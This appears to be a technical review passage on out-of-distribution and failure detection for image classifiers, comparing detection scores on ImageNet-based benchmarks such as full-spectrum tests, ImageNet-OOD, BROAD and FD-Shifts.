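Full-spectrum detection adds shifted images of known classes to the in-distribution test set, so a detector that flags every blurred picture scores worse. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposed three such tests. In the most practical one, a network learns to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from a single image bank in Valencia. The detector should accept chest X-rays from two other sources and flag bone X-rays and CT scans. Another test, based on CIFAR-10, also treats the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C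 and 10,000 ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes as in-distribution.

Zhang and colleagues built a version for ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD v1.5. They start with the 45,000 clean validation images and add three sets:

- 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, drawn evenly from its 75 combinations of corruption and severity.
- All 30,000 images of ImageNet-R, which show 200 ImageNet classes as paintings, cartoons, toys, sculptures and the like.
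- All 10,000 images of ImageNet-V2.

The novel-class sets stay the same, so any change in the AUROC comes from the added images. The ResNet-50 classifier correctly labels 76.2% of the clean images and 54.4% of the enlarged set.

The table gives the AUROC in per cent for the near-OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO. The full-spectrum figures for the maximum logit, energy, ViM and nearest neighbours are averages of the separate results in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026). The last column is calculated as explained below.

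| Score | Clean known images | Full-spectrum | Shifted known images only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 76.0 | 60.8 | 47 |
| Maximum logit | 76.5 | 57.5 | 40 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 56.6 | 39 |
| ViM | 72.1 | 52.5 | 35 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1 | 51.8 | 34 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 | 62.7 | 53 |
| SHE | 73.8 | 61.2 | 50 |
| MOS | 72.9 | 66.2 | 60 |

(GradNorm measures the gradient that would push the classifier's probabilities towards equality. SHE compares an image's features with stored patterns for the known classes.)

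Most detectors lose more than 10 points, and MSP loses 15. Even so, the full-spectrum column flatters them, because almost half of the known images are still clean. AUROC is an average over pairs, so the full-spectrum figure is a weighted mean:

AUROC(full) = (45/95) × AUROC(clean) + (50/95) × AUROC(shifted).

For MSP, solving this for the last term gives 47%. Given an image of a novel class and a shifted image of a known class, MSP is slightly more likely to rate the known-class image as out-of-distribution. ViM and nearest neighbours misrank about two in three such pairs.

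ImageNet-R supplies three-fifths of the shifted images and ImageNet-C only a fifth, so a full-spectrum result on ImageNet-1K depends more on paintings and toys than on corruptions such as blur and noise.

Zhang and colleagues single out MOS for its small loss, from 72.9% to 66.2%. Gram loses slightly less, by Guglielmo and Masana's figures, but it starts at only 61.7%. MOS trains the classifier with a two-level hierarchy, in which the thousand classes belong to broader groups, so it is not a post-hoc detector. The hierarchy plausibly explains its stability, because a blurred terrier may be hard to tell from other terriers but is still clearly a dog. The retrained classifier is less accurate on clean images, at 72.8%.

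Larger pre-training also helps. Zhang and colleagues compared three vision transformers of the same size: an ordinary ImageNet classifier, CLIP, and DINOv2, which learned its features from unlabelled images and had a linear classifier trained on top. DINOv2 beat the ordinary classifier on near-OOD and far-OOD images in both kinds of test. CLIP clearly beat the ordinary classifier on far-OOD images, but its near-OOD results were mixed.

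Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for counting it as an error when a detector flags a blurred dog. A person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call a blurred dog something unknown. And a system that withholds its prediction whenever the detector flags an image would lose the benefit of the classifier's robustness. The second reason holds only when the prediction is right. On the enlarged test set, the ResNet-50 mislabels 46% of the known-class images. A perfect full-spectrum detector would accept those images, so it would be a poor safeguard against wrong labels.

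### How ImageNet-OOD limits the change of source

Ahmed and Courville's objection to mixing datasets applies to many of the novel-class sets for ImageNet. Yang and colleagues point out that iNaturalist, SUN and Textures each cover a narrow domain, and that OpenImage-O, though hand-picked, comes from a different collection than ImageNet. Other sets contain known classes by mistake. ImageNet-O, for example, includes "pastry dough", although "dough" is an ImageNet-1K class.

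Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to try to avoid both problems. Its images come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1K's classes also come, so the two sets share a collection process. To find classes that are really new, they relied partly on WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree. They removed every ImageNet-1K class together with its ancestors and descendants in the tree, because an ancestor such as "frozen dessert" may contain pictures of ice cream, an ImageNet-1K class. They also removed everything under "organism", where the tree is unreliable. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but is neither an ancestor nor a descendant of "cattle".

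They then dealt with cases like the cat shown to a classifier of dogs and vehicles. For each known class, they found the ancestors it shares with other known classes and widened the class to a category one level below such an ancestor. Anything inside the widened category no longer counted as new. For example, "dog" becomes "animal", so the cat does not count as new.

Some look-alikes, such as violins and violas, remained after these steps, so the last step was manual. Checking each of the 5,074 remaining candidate classes against the 1,000 known ones would have taken over five million comparisons, so Yang and colleagues compared only classes with the same direct parent in the tree, which left 13,831 pairs. For example, "microwave" has the same parent as "coffee maker" and "oven". The shortcut assumes that classes on different branches seldom look alike, which isn't always true. Nearly every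 picture of an "Aqualung" shows a scuba diver, and "scuba diver" is a known class. After 20 hours of selection and a six-hour review for mislabelled images, they had 31,807 images of 637 classes.

The resulting set is a clean test of one kind of novelty, unfamiliar objects and scenes. It leaves out all organisms, so it can't test how a detector treats an unknown animal, even though ImageNet-1K contains many animals.

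### Results for 13 networks

Yang and colleagues tested nine detection scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent. In the first four columns of figures, the detector should flag ImageNet-OOD and accept the dataset named in the column heading. In the last column, it should flag OpenImage-O and accept clean ImageNet.

| Score | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Clean ImageNet | Clean ImageNet, OpenImage-O novel |
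| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 | 79.8 | 84.6 |
| Maximum logit | 52.3 | 40.4 | 41.0 | 80.5 | 87.9 |
| Energy | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 | 79.9 | 87.6 |
| Max-Cosine | 55.4 | 36.3 | 38.0 | 80.7 | 85.8 |
| ASH-B | 51.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 | 79.5 | 90.1 |
| ViM | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 | 79.8 | 88.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| ReAct | 41.4 | 35.0 | 36.9 | 63.4 | 82.7 |
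| Nearest neighbours | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 | 59.3 | 76.0 |

The nearest-neighbour score's AUROC of 39.7% means that it rates a corrupted image of a known class as more suspicious than an image of a novel class in about 60 of 100 pairs. The score also rates novel classes as more suspicious than clean images of known classes, in 59.3% of pairs. The AUROC is therefore below 50% because corruption raises the score more than novelty does, not because the score's sign is reversed. Reversing the sign would raise the AUROC to 60.3%, but the detector would then rate novel images as more familiar than clean ones in most pairs.

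If the scores of clean, novel and corrupted images are all normally distributed with the same spread, MSP's results imply that a new class raises the score by 1.18 standard deviations and corruption raises it by 0.98. For ViM, the figures are 1.18 and 1.31, so it responds as strongly as MSP to a new class but a third more strongly to corruption. The same assumption implies that MSP would tell ImageNet-C from clean ImageNet with an AUROC of about 76%, and ViM with about 82%. These rough estimates are close to the 78.5% and 84.9% that Mondal and colleagues measured with a ResNet-50.

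Every score does worse against paintings and sketches than against corruption, and the gap is largest for Max-Cosine. This score uses only the angle between the features and the class weights, not their lengths. On ImageNet-C it nearly equals MSP, as we would expect if corruption mainly shortens the feature vector. On ImageNet-R it falls to 36.3%, presumably because a cartoon of a dog also changes the vector's direction.

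Flagging corrupted images would be less of a problem if the classifier got those images wrong anyway. Yang and colleagues checked this by setting each detector's threshold to catch 75% of ImageNet-OOD and counting how many correctly classified images it flagged.

| Score | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
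| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

ViM and MSP have the same AUROC on clean images, and at this threshold they reject about the same share of the clean images that the classifier labels correctly. On corrupted images that the classifier labels correctly, ViM rejects 85% and MSP rejects 54%. A test on clean images alone would not reveal this difference.

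### Do newer scores detect new classes any better?

On OpenImage-O, the maximum logit, ViM and ASH-B beat MSP by 3.3, 4.3 and 5.5 points respectively. On ImageNet-OOD, the best of the eight newer scores, Max-Cosine, beats MSP by only 0.9 points, while ViM no longer improves on MSP and ASH-B does slightly worse. Under failure detection, MSP beats all eight. Yang and colleagues also tried ODIN and OpenMax, an older method for unknown classes, on a single ResNet-50, and both gained about one point over MSP's 79.2%.

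Among the images on which a newer score and MSP disagree most, ViM tends to flag pictures that look like textures, and ASH-B tends to flag pictures containing text. OpenImage-O seems to have more pictures from visually different domains than ImageNet-OOD, which may explain the larger gains on OpenImage-O. If so, part of the apparent progress on new classes was progress in detecting a different style of picture.

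The averages are somewhat unfair to a few methods because Yang and colleagues used the settings that each method's inventors had recommended for ImageNet, which may not suit all 13 networks. This seems to explain ReAct's 63.4%, since Zhang and colleagues, who tuned settings on separate validation images, measured 77.4% for ReAct on near-OOD sets with one ResNet-50. But their results support the main finding. The best post-hoc method beat MSP by about two points on those near-OOD sets (78.2% against 76.0%), compared with over ten points on far-OOD sets.

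### Matched distances, a zoomed ostrich and untrained networks

ImageNet-R could be easier to detect than ImageNet-OOD simply because its images are further from the training data. To test this, Yang and colleagues compared images at similar distances. They measured how far each image in the two sets is from its closest ImageNet-1K image, using the features of a separate network trained without labels on a different collection of photographs. They then sorted each set by this distance into 100 subsets and computed the AUROC of every subset against clean ImageNet. For the ImageNet-R subsets, the AUROC measures shift detection, and a detector that ignored style would score 50%.

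More distant subsets were easier to detect in both sets, but at similar distances the newer scores detected ImageNet-R more easily than ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues fitted a straight line for AUROC against distance in each set. For energy, the 95% confidence interval for the intercept was 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. The intervals also did not overlap for ViM and ReAct, but they did for MSP. The intercept is the fitted AUROC at distance zero, so the gap between intercepts represents the gap at other distances only if the two lines have similar slopes. The result also depends on how one network measures distance. Still, the result makes it unlikely that ImageNet-R is easier to detect only because it is further away.

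The ostrich picture is a single illustrative example. A ResNet-50 classified it correctly with nearly 100% confidence, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all scored it as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in a little, the ResNet-50 made the same prediction with 98% confidence. MSP scored the zoomed picture as more familiar than 95.3% of the novel images, compared with 83.7% for energy, 61.6% for ViM and 61.4% for ReAct. With each threshold set to catch 75% of the novel images, MSP and energy would accept the zoomed ostrich, and ViM and ReAct would flag it.

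One of their tests used five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has no familiar classes, so every comparison with clean ImageNet should give a result near 50%. The comparison with ImageNet-OOD did, but strongly blurred images scored as less familiar than clean ones, and images with strong noise scored as more familiar. ImageNet-R images also tended to score as more familiar. Two other kinds of untrained network gave similar results, except for ViM on one of them.

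Detection scores can therefore react to blur and noise without any learned knowledge of classes, because even random filters respond differently to a smooth picture and a grainy one. Trained networks may react for a different reason. With the trained ResNet-50 in BROAD, MSP rated noisy images as much more suspicious than clean ones, the opposite of what happens with random weights, so training must change the reaction to noise. The random-weight test is more informative about the data. A random network's scores don't separate ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet, which suggests that the two sets have similar low-level statistics, as ImageNet-OOD's makers intended.

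### Why another benchmark favours the scores that react to magnitude

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) recommends the maximum logit and energy, two of the scores that perform worse than MSP in Yang and colleagues' tests with shifted images. The paper calls these scores "magnitude-aware" because they depend on the length of the feature vector. Images of novel classes tend to have shorter feature vectors than images of known classes.

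The benchmark by Wang, Vaze and Han also separates novel classes from covariate shift. The novel classes come from the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), which has an easy and a hard set for ImageNet. SSB also has versions for finer distinctions, including one that splits the 200 bird species in the CUB dataset into known and unknown. For covariate shift, the benchmark uses ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and Waterbirds, which shows the CUB birds against new backgrounds. The table gives the AUROC in per cent with a ResNet-50, averaged over five runs.

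| Score | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | SSB ImageNet, easy / hard | SSB birds, easy / hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 64.6 | 80.5 | 80.2 / 75.0 | 88.1 / 79.4 |
| Maximum logit | 67.9 | 86.7 | 80.3 / 75.1 | 88.3 / 79.3 |
| Energy | 68.1 | 87.0 | 79.8 / 75.0 | 88.8 / 79.1 |

The two studies found the same behaviour, but their results seem to conflict because they label corrupted images of known classes differently. Wang, Vaze and Han use shift detection for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, so flagging a corrupted dog counts as correct, while the other study counts it as an error. On those two datasets, the maximum logit beats MSP by three to six points. On novel classes, where both studies use the same labelling rule, the three scores all average 80.7%.

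Wang, Vaze and Han would like a classifier to withstand covariate shift, such as when a car that learned to recognise traffic by day drives at night. Since accuracy usually drops under such a shift, they also want to detect it. To weigh these competing aims together, they propose outlier-aware accuracy. At a given threshold, it counts the accepted images that the classifier labels correctly and the out-of-distribution images that the detector flags and the classifier would have mislabelled, then divides by the total number of images. Averaged over thresholds, the measure is 0.661 for MSP, 0.658 for the maximum logit and 0.655 for energy. The differences are tiny, but the order is reversed from their shift-detection results because flagging a corrupted image no longer raises the score if the classifier labels it correctly.

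Some evidence suggests that magnitude helps detect new classes on small datasets. On four tests that hold out classes from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, the average AUROC was 88.9% for MSP and 90.3% for both the maximum logit and energy. The advantage depends on how the network is trained, though. When Wang, Vaze and Han trained on blends of two images, MSP scored 87.8% on six other novel-class sets, while energy scored 83.5%.

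Training with a sample of outlier images (outlier exposure) also looked much better on small datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, it raised MSP's average on those six sets from 93.4% to 98.6%. On the large benchmark, with scene photographs as the outliers, it raised the maximum logit's result on the easy ImageNet set from 80.3% to 82.4% but lowered its result on the easy bird set from 88.3% to 79.2%. Wang, Vaze and Han found that the method works better the closer the outliers are to the test images. Their 300,000 outlier images happened to be close to the test images used with CIFAR-10, but for ImageNet-sized problems it is hard to find outliers that cover every kind of novelty.

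### Ranked activation shift and ASH

A detector could try to ignore magnitude altogether. Guglielmo and Masana's ranked activation shift (RAS) does this by giving every image the same set of feature values:

1. It sorts the feature values of each training image by size and averages these sorted lists into one reference list.
2. For a test image, it replaces the largest feature value with the largest reference value, the second largest with the second, and so on.
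3. It computes the energy score from the result.

With the reference list (4, 1, 0.5), an image with features (6, 0, 2) becomes (4, 0.5, 1). This keeps only the order of the features, so halving every feature doesn't change the result, just as it doesn't change the nearest-neighbour score.

With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, RAS averages 86.6% over the five standard novel-class sets when the known images are clean, and 70.3% in the full-spectrum test. Plain energy falls from 84.0% to 66.7%. RAS loses 16 points and energy loses 17, which suggests that most of the drop comes from changes in which features are active, and little from overall shrinkage.

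The table gives Guglielmo and Masana's full-spectrum results for ImageNet-1K, as AUROC in per cent.

| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 56.7 | 64.9 | 76.4 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 67.7 |
| Energy | 52.9 | 60.3 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.2 | 66.7 |
| RAS | 51.5 | 63.2 | 82.7 | 78.1 | 75.9 | 70.3 |
| GradNorm | 61.3 | 64.1 | 87.6 | 86.0 | 76.9 | 75.2 |
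| ASH | 54.7 | 66.4 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 81.5 | 76.3 |

ASH has the best average of the listed methods, 8.5 points above MSP. Nearly all of this lead comes from plants and animals, textures and OpenImage-O, the sets where large differences in style or domain can help. On SSB-hard, which takes its images from ImageNet-21K as ImageNet-OOD does, ASH is two points behind MSP and RAS is close to chance. The ranking is similar for a ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes. ASH averages 67.2%, RAS 63.6% and MSP 61.4%, but on SSB-hard ASH and MSP both score 51% and RAS scores 47%.

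ASH outperforms the other methods in the table when novel images look very different from the training data, even if some of the known images are shifted. When the novel images show unfamiliar objects photographed in the usual way, no method in the table performs well, and ASH no longer leads.

### When the novel images are corrupted too

Full-spectrum tests pair shifted images of known classes with clean images of novel ones, but outdoor fog affects both. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, therefore applied each of the 15 standard corruptions, at severity 5, to both groups. Scoring foggy images as more novel should hurt a detector's results less in this test, because fog raises the scores of both groups.

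On ImageNet, the performance of scores that rely on statistics of the training features, such as Mahalanobis distance, ViM and nearest neighbours, fell to about 50% under strong corruption. Corruption can therefore be mistaken for novelty, and strong corruption also makes it harder to tell known images from novel ones with these scores.

The features of corrupted images still distinguish novel classes from known ones. Lee and colleagues averaged the features of all the corrupted known images and of all the corrupted novel ones, and scored each image by its relative distance to the two averages. This "oracle" separated the groups very well, whether or not the images were corrupted. Distance from a fixed reference point can miss this difference. Suppose two features each vary with a standard deviation of 1. Clean known images centre on (0, 0) and novel ones on (3, 0), and fog adds 10 to the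 second feature of both. The centres are now 10 and 10.4 units from the training average, so distance from that average separates the groups with an AUROC of only about 62%. The first feature alone still gives an AUROC of 98%.

The oracle can't be used as a detector in practice, because it needs the labels of the test images. Lee and colleagues' detector, DART, instead estimates the two averages from unlabelled batches as they arrive, and on corrupted ImageNet it beat the other methods by at least nine points. In their main tests, half the images in every batch are novel, which makes the task easier than it might be in use. The novel images come from ImageNet-O, iNaturalist, Textures and two collections of scenes. Most of these differ from ImageNet in more than their classes, so the oracle may partly be separating photographs by their source.

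## Flagging the images a classifier gets wrong

Failure detection aims to flag only the images that the classifier mislabels. For a user who wants to know which labels to trust, this is more useful than accepting every blurred image of a known class or flagging every one. The case for failure detection came out of a dispute over those two policies.

### The dispute over the blurred dog

Zhang and colleagues would accept the blurred dog, since a person wouldn't call it unknown and flagging it may discard a usable prediction. Guille-Escuret and colleagues reply that robustness often can't be achieved, and that "it may be easier to raise a warning flag" than to give the right answer. They add that many detectors leave the classifier unchanged, whereas training for robustness may reduce accuracy on ordinary images, though researchers disagree about whether it does.

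Averly and Chao propose that a detector should flag the images its classifier gets wrong. A strong classifier should therefore label a blurred dog that a weak one should decline to label. Jaeger and colleagues reach the same rule by comparing the goal of OOD detection with how it is tested. Most papers state that they want to stop classifiers from failing silently, but then test whether a detector recognises images from another dataset. For corrupted images, the label "outlier" is also subjective, because no natural amount of blur separates normal pictures from abnormal ones, whereas whether a classifier has mislabelled a picture has a definite answer.

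Suppose a classifier labels two blurred photographs "dog", but one shows a cat. For a user who wants correct labels, the wasted-prediction argument holds only for the dog, and the argument for a warning holds only for the cat. How many correct predictions would be wasted by flagging every corrupted image depends on the classifier's accuracy on those images. At the highest severity, BROAD's ResNet-50 labels only 6% of noisy images correctly, so flagging them all would waste few correct predictions. Its transformer labels 76% of brightened images correctly, so flagging them all would discard about three correct predictions for every error caught.

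The argument about what a person would say matters more to someone looking for new classes. That user has no interest in either blurred photograph, and failure detection would not help them much. OpenOOD's ResNet-50 mislabels 46% of the known-class images in the full-spectrum test. If 100 of 10,000 images showed new classes, a perfect failure detector would flag about 4,600, and the user would have to search those for the 100 new ones. Yang and colleagues defend new-class detection for this purpose, especially for systems that keep learning after deployment.

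Averly and Chao measured the drawbacks of the blanket policies. They set the MSP threshold to accept 95% of clean ImageNet images and applied it to four sets of shifted images of known classes. One set, ImageNet-A, contains natural photographs that its makers chose because a classifier got them wrong with high confidence. In each cell, the first figure is the classifier's accuracy and the second is the share of images that MSP accepts.

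| Test images | ResNet-50 | CLIP, ResNet-50 | CLIP, large transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.4% / 93.9% | 59.5% / 95.4% | 75.8% / 94.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1% / 65.7% | 35.5% / 78.4% | 59.6% / 87.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2% / 71.6% | 60.6% / 92.3% | 87.7% / 96.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0% / 81.5% | 22.8% / 89.5% | 70.7% / 91.2% |

Many of the labels are right and many are wrong, so neither accepting nor flagging every image works well. On sketches, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the more accurate classifiers also accept more of the shifted images. This is a worse result under shift detection, but under failure detection it is mostly the right behaviour for the large CLIP network on ImageNet-R. MSP can do very badly under failure detection. With the ordinary ResNet-50, it accepts 81.5% of the images in ImageNet-A, and the classifier mislabels all of those images.

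One difficulty specific to failure detection is that a classifier can be right by luck. Suppose it gives two very blurry pictures the same 50% confidence and classifies only one correctly. The detector must accept that one and flag the other, although nothing in the classifier's output distinguishes them. A perfect score may therefore be unattainable on strongly corrupted images.

### Risk-coverage curves

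The simplest metric for failure detection is the AUROC, which measures how well a score separates wrong predictions from correct ones. It works well for comparing several scores on one fixed classifier. But some methods change the classifier, for example by training it with a different loss, so each method is evaluated on a different set of errors. Jaeger and colleagues warn that a method could then get a higher AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect, even though this lowers accuracy.

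They recommend the risk-coverage curve instead. Coverage is the share of images that the detector accepts, and risk is the share of wrong predictions among those accepted:

risk = (accepted known-class images with wrong labels + accepted novel images) / all accepted images.

The risk-coverage curve shows how the risk changes as the detector accepts more images, step by step, from only the most familiar one to all of them. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over these steps, and lower is better.

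For example, the detector accepts the six images from the beginning of this report in order from least to most suspicious. The last column shows the result if a better classifier recognises the blurred cat but the detector's scores stay the same.

| Newly accepted image | Coverage | Risk, original classifier | Risk, better classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean dog | 1/6 | 0% | 0% |
| Clean cat | 2/6 | 0% | 0% |
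| Novel class, first image | 3/6 | 33% | 33% |
| Blurred dog | 4/6 | 25% | 25% |
| Blurred cat | 5/6 | 40% | 20% |
| Novel class, second image | 6/6 | 50% | 33% |

The change lowers the average risk (AURC) from 24.7% to 18.6%, which is better, but also lowers the AUROC from 89% to 75%, which is worse. The AURC improves because the user receives fewer wrong labels, which matters more than the false alarm on the blurred cat.

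In exchange, the AURC depends heavily on how many errors there are. A random detector's risk equals the overall error rate e at every coverage, so its expected AURC is e. A perfect detector accepts every correct prediction before the first wrong one, and its AURC is

e + (1 − e) × ln(1 − e).

When the classifier's error rate is 30%, the lowest possible AURC is about 5%, and an AURC of 10% would be a good result. On a test set with an error rate of 10%, random scores would achieve the same AURC.

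The AURC also penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a classifier gets one of six images wrong, the AURC is 41% when the detector accepts that image first and 3% when it accepts it last. A newer measure, the AUGRC (area under the generalised risk-coverage curve), divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all images, accepted or not. In the same two cases, the AUGRC is 17% and 3%.

### The FD-Shifts benchmark

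Jaeger and colleagues used the AURC to compare methods from four research fields that had rarely tested against one another. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, covers six image datasets, including microscope images of tissue and photographs from wildlife cameras. It has three kinds of shift:

- **Corruption:** the 15 standard types at five severities, applied to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.
- **Unseen subclasses:** new varieties of a known class. In one test, the classifier learns the broad groups of CIFAR-100, such as a group of related animals, with one member of each group missing from training.
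- **New classes:** either another dataset or classes held out from training. The tests rotate CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and SVHN (house numbers).

The table gives CIFAR-100 results as AURC × 1,000, so 289 means that 28.9% of accepted predictions are wrong on average. The convolutional network and the vision transformer differ in pre-training as well as design.

| Test images | Convolutional, MSP | Convolutional, maximum logit | Transformer, MSP | Transformer, maximum logit | Transformer, Mahalanobis |
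| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 70.2 | 87.6 | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted | 289 | 312 | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| Unseen subclasses | 230 | 233 | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 312 | 318 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| New classes from SVHN | 533 | 544 | 456 | 452 | 470 |

The main finding is that no method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of failures. On clean images and every shift except new classes, the best or nearly best score was either plain MSP or MSP averaged over 50 runs of the network with random units switched off. Averaging did not always help. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it improved the AURC from 93.0 to 81.4 with the convolutional network but worsened it from 9.8 to 18.2 with the transformer.

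Scores designed for OOD detection did best on new classes that look very different from the training data, but even there the margins were often small. This is partly because every image from a new class counts as a failure, which raises even a perfect detector's score. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the new classes, MSP scored 429 and the maximum logit 421. SVHN's test set has 26,032 images and CIFAR-10's has 10,000, so if the test used them all, nearly three quarters of the images were failures and a perfect detector would still have scored about 380.

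Whether ConfidNet beats averaged MSP depends on the metric. ConfidNet trains an extra network to predict how much probability the classifier gives to the true class. The paper that introduced it reported that it had a better failure AUROC than averaged MSP on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. But the random switching-off of units (dropout) used for averaged MSP also made the classifier more accurate. AURC reflects both effects, and on clean images averaged MSP had the lower (better) AURC, at 5.23 against 5.32 on CIFAR-10 and 67.0 against 72.7 on CIFAR-100.

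MSP is still unsafe despite its lead, because an average of 29% of the convolutional network's accepted predictions on corrupted CIFAR-100 images were wrong. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) also reports that MSP was overconfident on clean and corrupted CIFAR-100 images, at every severity of corruption. The transformer's AURC is much lower mainly because it is more accurate. Jaeger and colleagues found that its scores ranked errors about as well as the convolutional network's.

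They also found a rounding error that can make MSP look worse than it is. When one logit is far above the rest, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the top probability to exactly 1, so all such images get the same score. This happened to 82% of clean CIFAR-10 images with the transformer. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised MSP's failure AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9%. Tests that use 32-bit numbers to compute MSP on transformers may therefore underrate it, under any of the labelling rules.

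### Do better classifiers make errors easier to spot?

Averly and Chao compared MSP, the maximum logit, energy, GradNorm and ViM on several ImageNet classifiers. For every classifier, MSP was best at catching misclassified clean images. It was also generally best at separating right from wrong predictions on the four shifted sets. No score was consistently best on novel classes.

They also report that errors on shifted images are easier to detect when the classifier is more accurate on those images. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because their F1 score rises with the classifier's accuracy even if the detector flags no errors. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted predictions that are correct and the share of correct predictions that the detector accepts. A detector that accepts every image therefore has an F1 of 2a/(1 + a), where a is the classifier's accuracy.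 On ImageNet-R, that gives 53% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 93% for the large CLIP network. F1 still allows a fair comparison of different detectors on the same classifier, so the result for MSP stands.

They advise setting the threshold to accept 95% of the clean images that the classifier gets right, whereas researchers usually accept 95% of all clean images. Their threshold is stricter because misclassified images tend to get more suspicious scores. It rejected more novel images with every score they tested. MSP improved the most, enough to match the newer scores.

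### ImageNet-OOD under failure detection

Yang and colleagues evaluated the same nine scores on the same 13 networks under both rules. When ImageNet-C supplies the known images, the detector should flag ImageNet-OOD images under both rules. Under failure detection, it should also flag the corrupted images that the network mislabels. The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

| Score | New-class detection, ImageNet-C | Failure detection, ImageNet-C | Failure detection, ImageNet-R | Failure detection, clean ImageNet |
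| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 55.5 | 80.8 | 76.1 | 86.9 |
| Maximum logit | 52.3 | 76.9 | 68.9 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 51.5 | 75.5 | 66.4 | 83.1 |
| Max-Cosine | 55.4 | 73.5 | 71.5 | 84.8 |
| ViM | 46.4 | 70.7 | 67.1 | 82.5 |
| ASH-B | 51.5 | 67.7 | 71.7 | 81.0 |
| ReAct | 41.4 | 60.2 | 47.9 | 65.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 43.6 | 57.1 | 58.4 | 65.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 39.7 | 51.9 | 52.7 | 55.0 |

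MSP rises from barely better than chance under new-class detection to 80.8% under failure detection, even though it gives each image the same score in both. Corrupted images that the network mislabels tend to get low confidence, which counts as a mistake in new-class detection but a success in failure detection. The nearest-neighbour score also improves, but only to 51.9%, so it hardly distinguishes failures from correct predictions. Max-Cosine ties with MSP on new-class detection and is seven points behind on failure detection.

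The failure figures compare correct predictions with a combined group of novel images and wrong predictions on known classes. Each kind of failure counts in proportion to its number of images, so a test with more corrupted images per novel image could give a different AUROC for the same detector.

The two rules also give opposite rankings of the maximum logit and MSP on clean ImageNet. The maximum logit beats MSP by 0.7 points in new-class detection but loses by 2.8 points in failure detection. It does better on new classes because it ranks more of the misclassified known images as safe, while MSP is slightly better at ranking correctly classified images as safe.

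A small example shows how this can happen:

| Image | Two highest logits | MSP | Largest logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known class, misclassified | 10, 9.8 | 0.55 | 10 |
| Known class, classified correctly | 9, 4 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Novel class | 6, 5 | 0.73 | 6 |

The other logits are too low to matter. In new-class detection, the novel image should look more suspicious than the misclassified one, and only the maximum logit ranks them correctly. In failure detection, the detector should flag both of these images, so their order doesn't matter. The misclassified image should instead look more suspicious than the correctly classified one, and only MSP ranks that pair correctly. A user who chooses the maximum logit for its new-class results would therefore let more wrong labels through.

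### BROAD and the agreement between two rules

Guille-Escuret and colleagues are more optimistic, suggesting that a designer may not have to sacrifice error detection to detect corruption, or vice versa. They tested 17 scores on both tasks, using four corruptions at severity 5, and describe the methods' relative performance as "remarkably consistent".

The table gives some of their AUROCs for ResNet-50, in per cent. (DICE computes an energy score after removing the less important connections in the last layer.)

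| Score | Four corruptions, shift | Four corruptions, errors | Brightness, shift | Brightness, errors | Clean images, errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 86.7 | 95.9 | 70.3 | 92.8 | 86.3 |
| Energy | 91.1 | 96.6 | 75.8 | 90.9 | 76.0 |
| DICE | 91.4 | 95.5 | 76.2 | 88.1 | 70.0 |
| ViM | 87.0 | 93.0 | 72.8 | 86.6 | 73.7 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.4 | 89.9 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 54.7 |

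The rankings of the 17 scores are only moderately consistent between the two tests on corruptions. MSP rises from 14th to 5th with ResNet-50 and from 15th to 4th with the transformer, while DICE falls from 2nd to 14th with the transformer. The rank correlation between the two sets of averages is about 0.67 for ResNet-50 and 0.44 for the transformer, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

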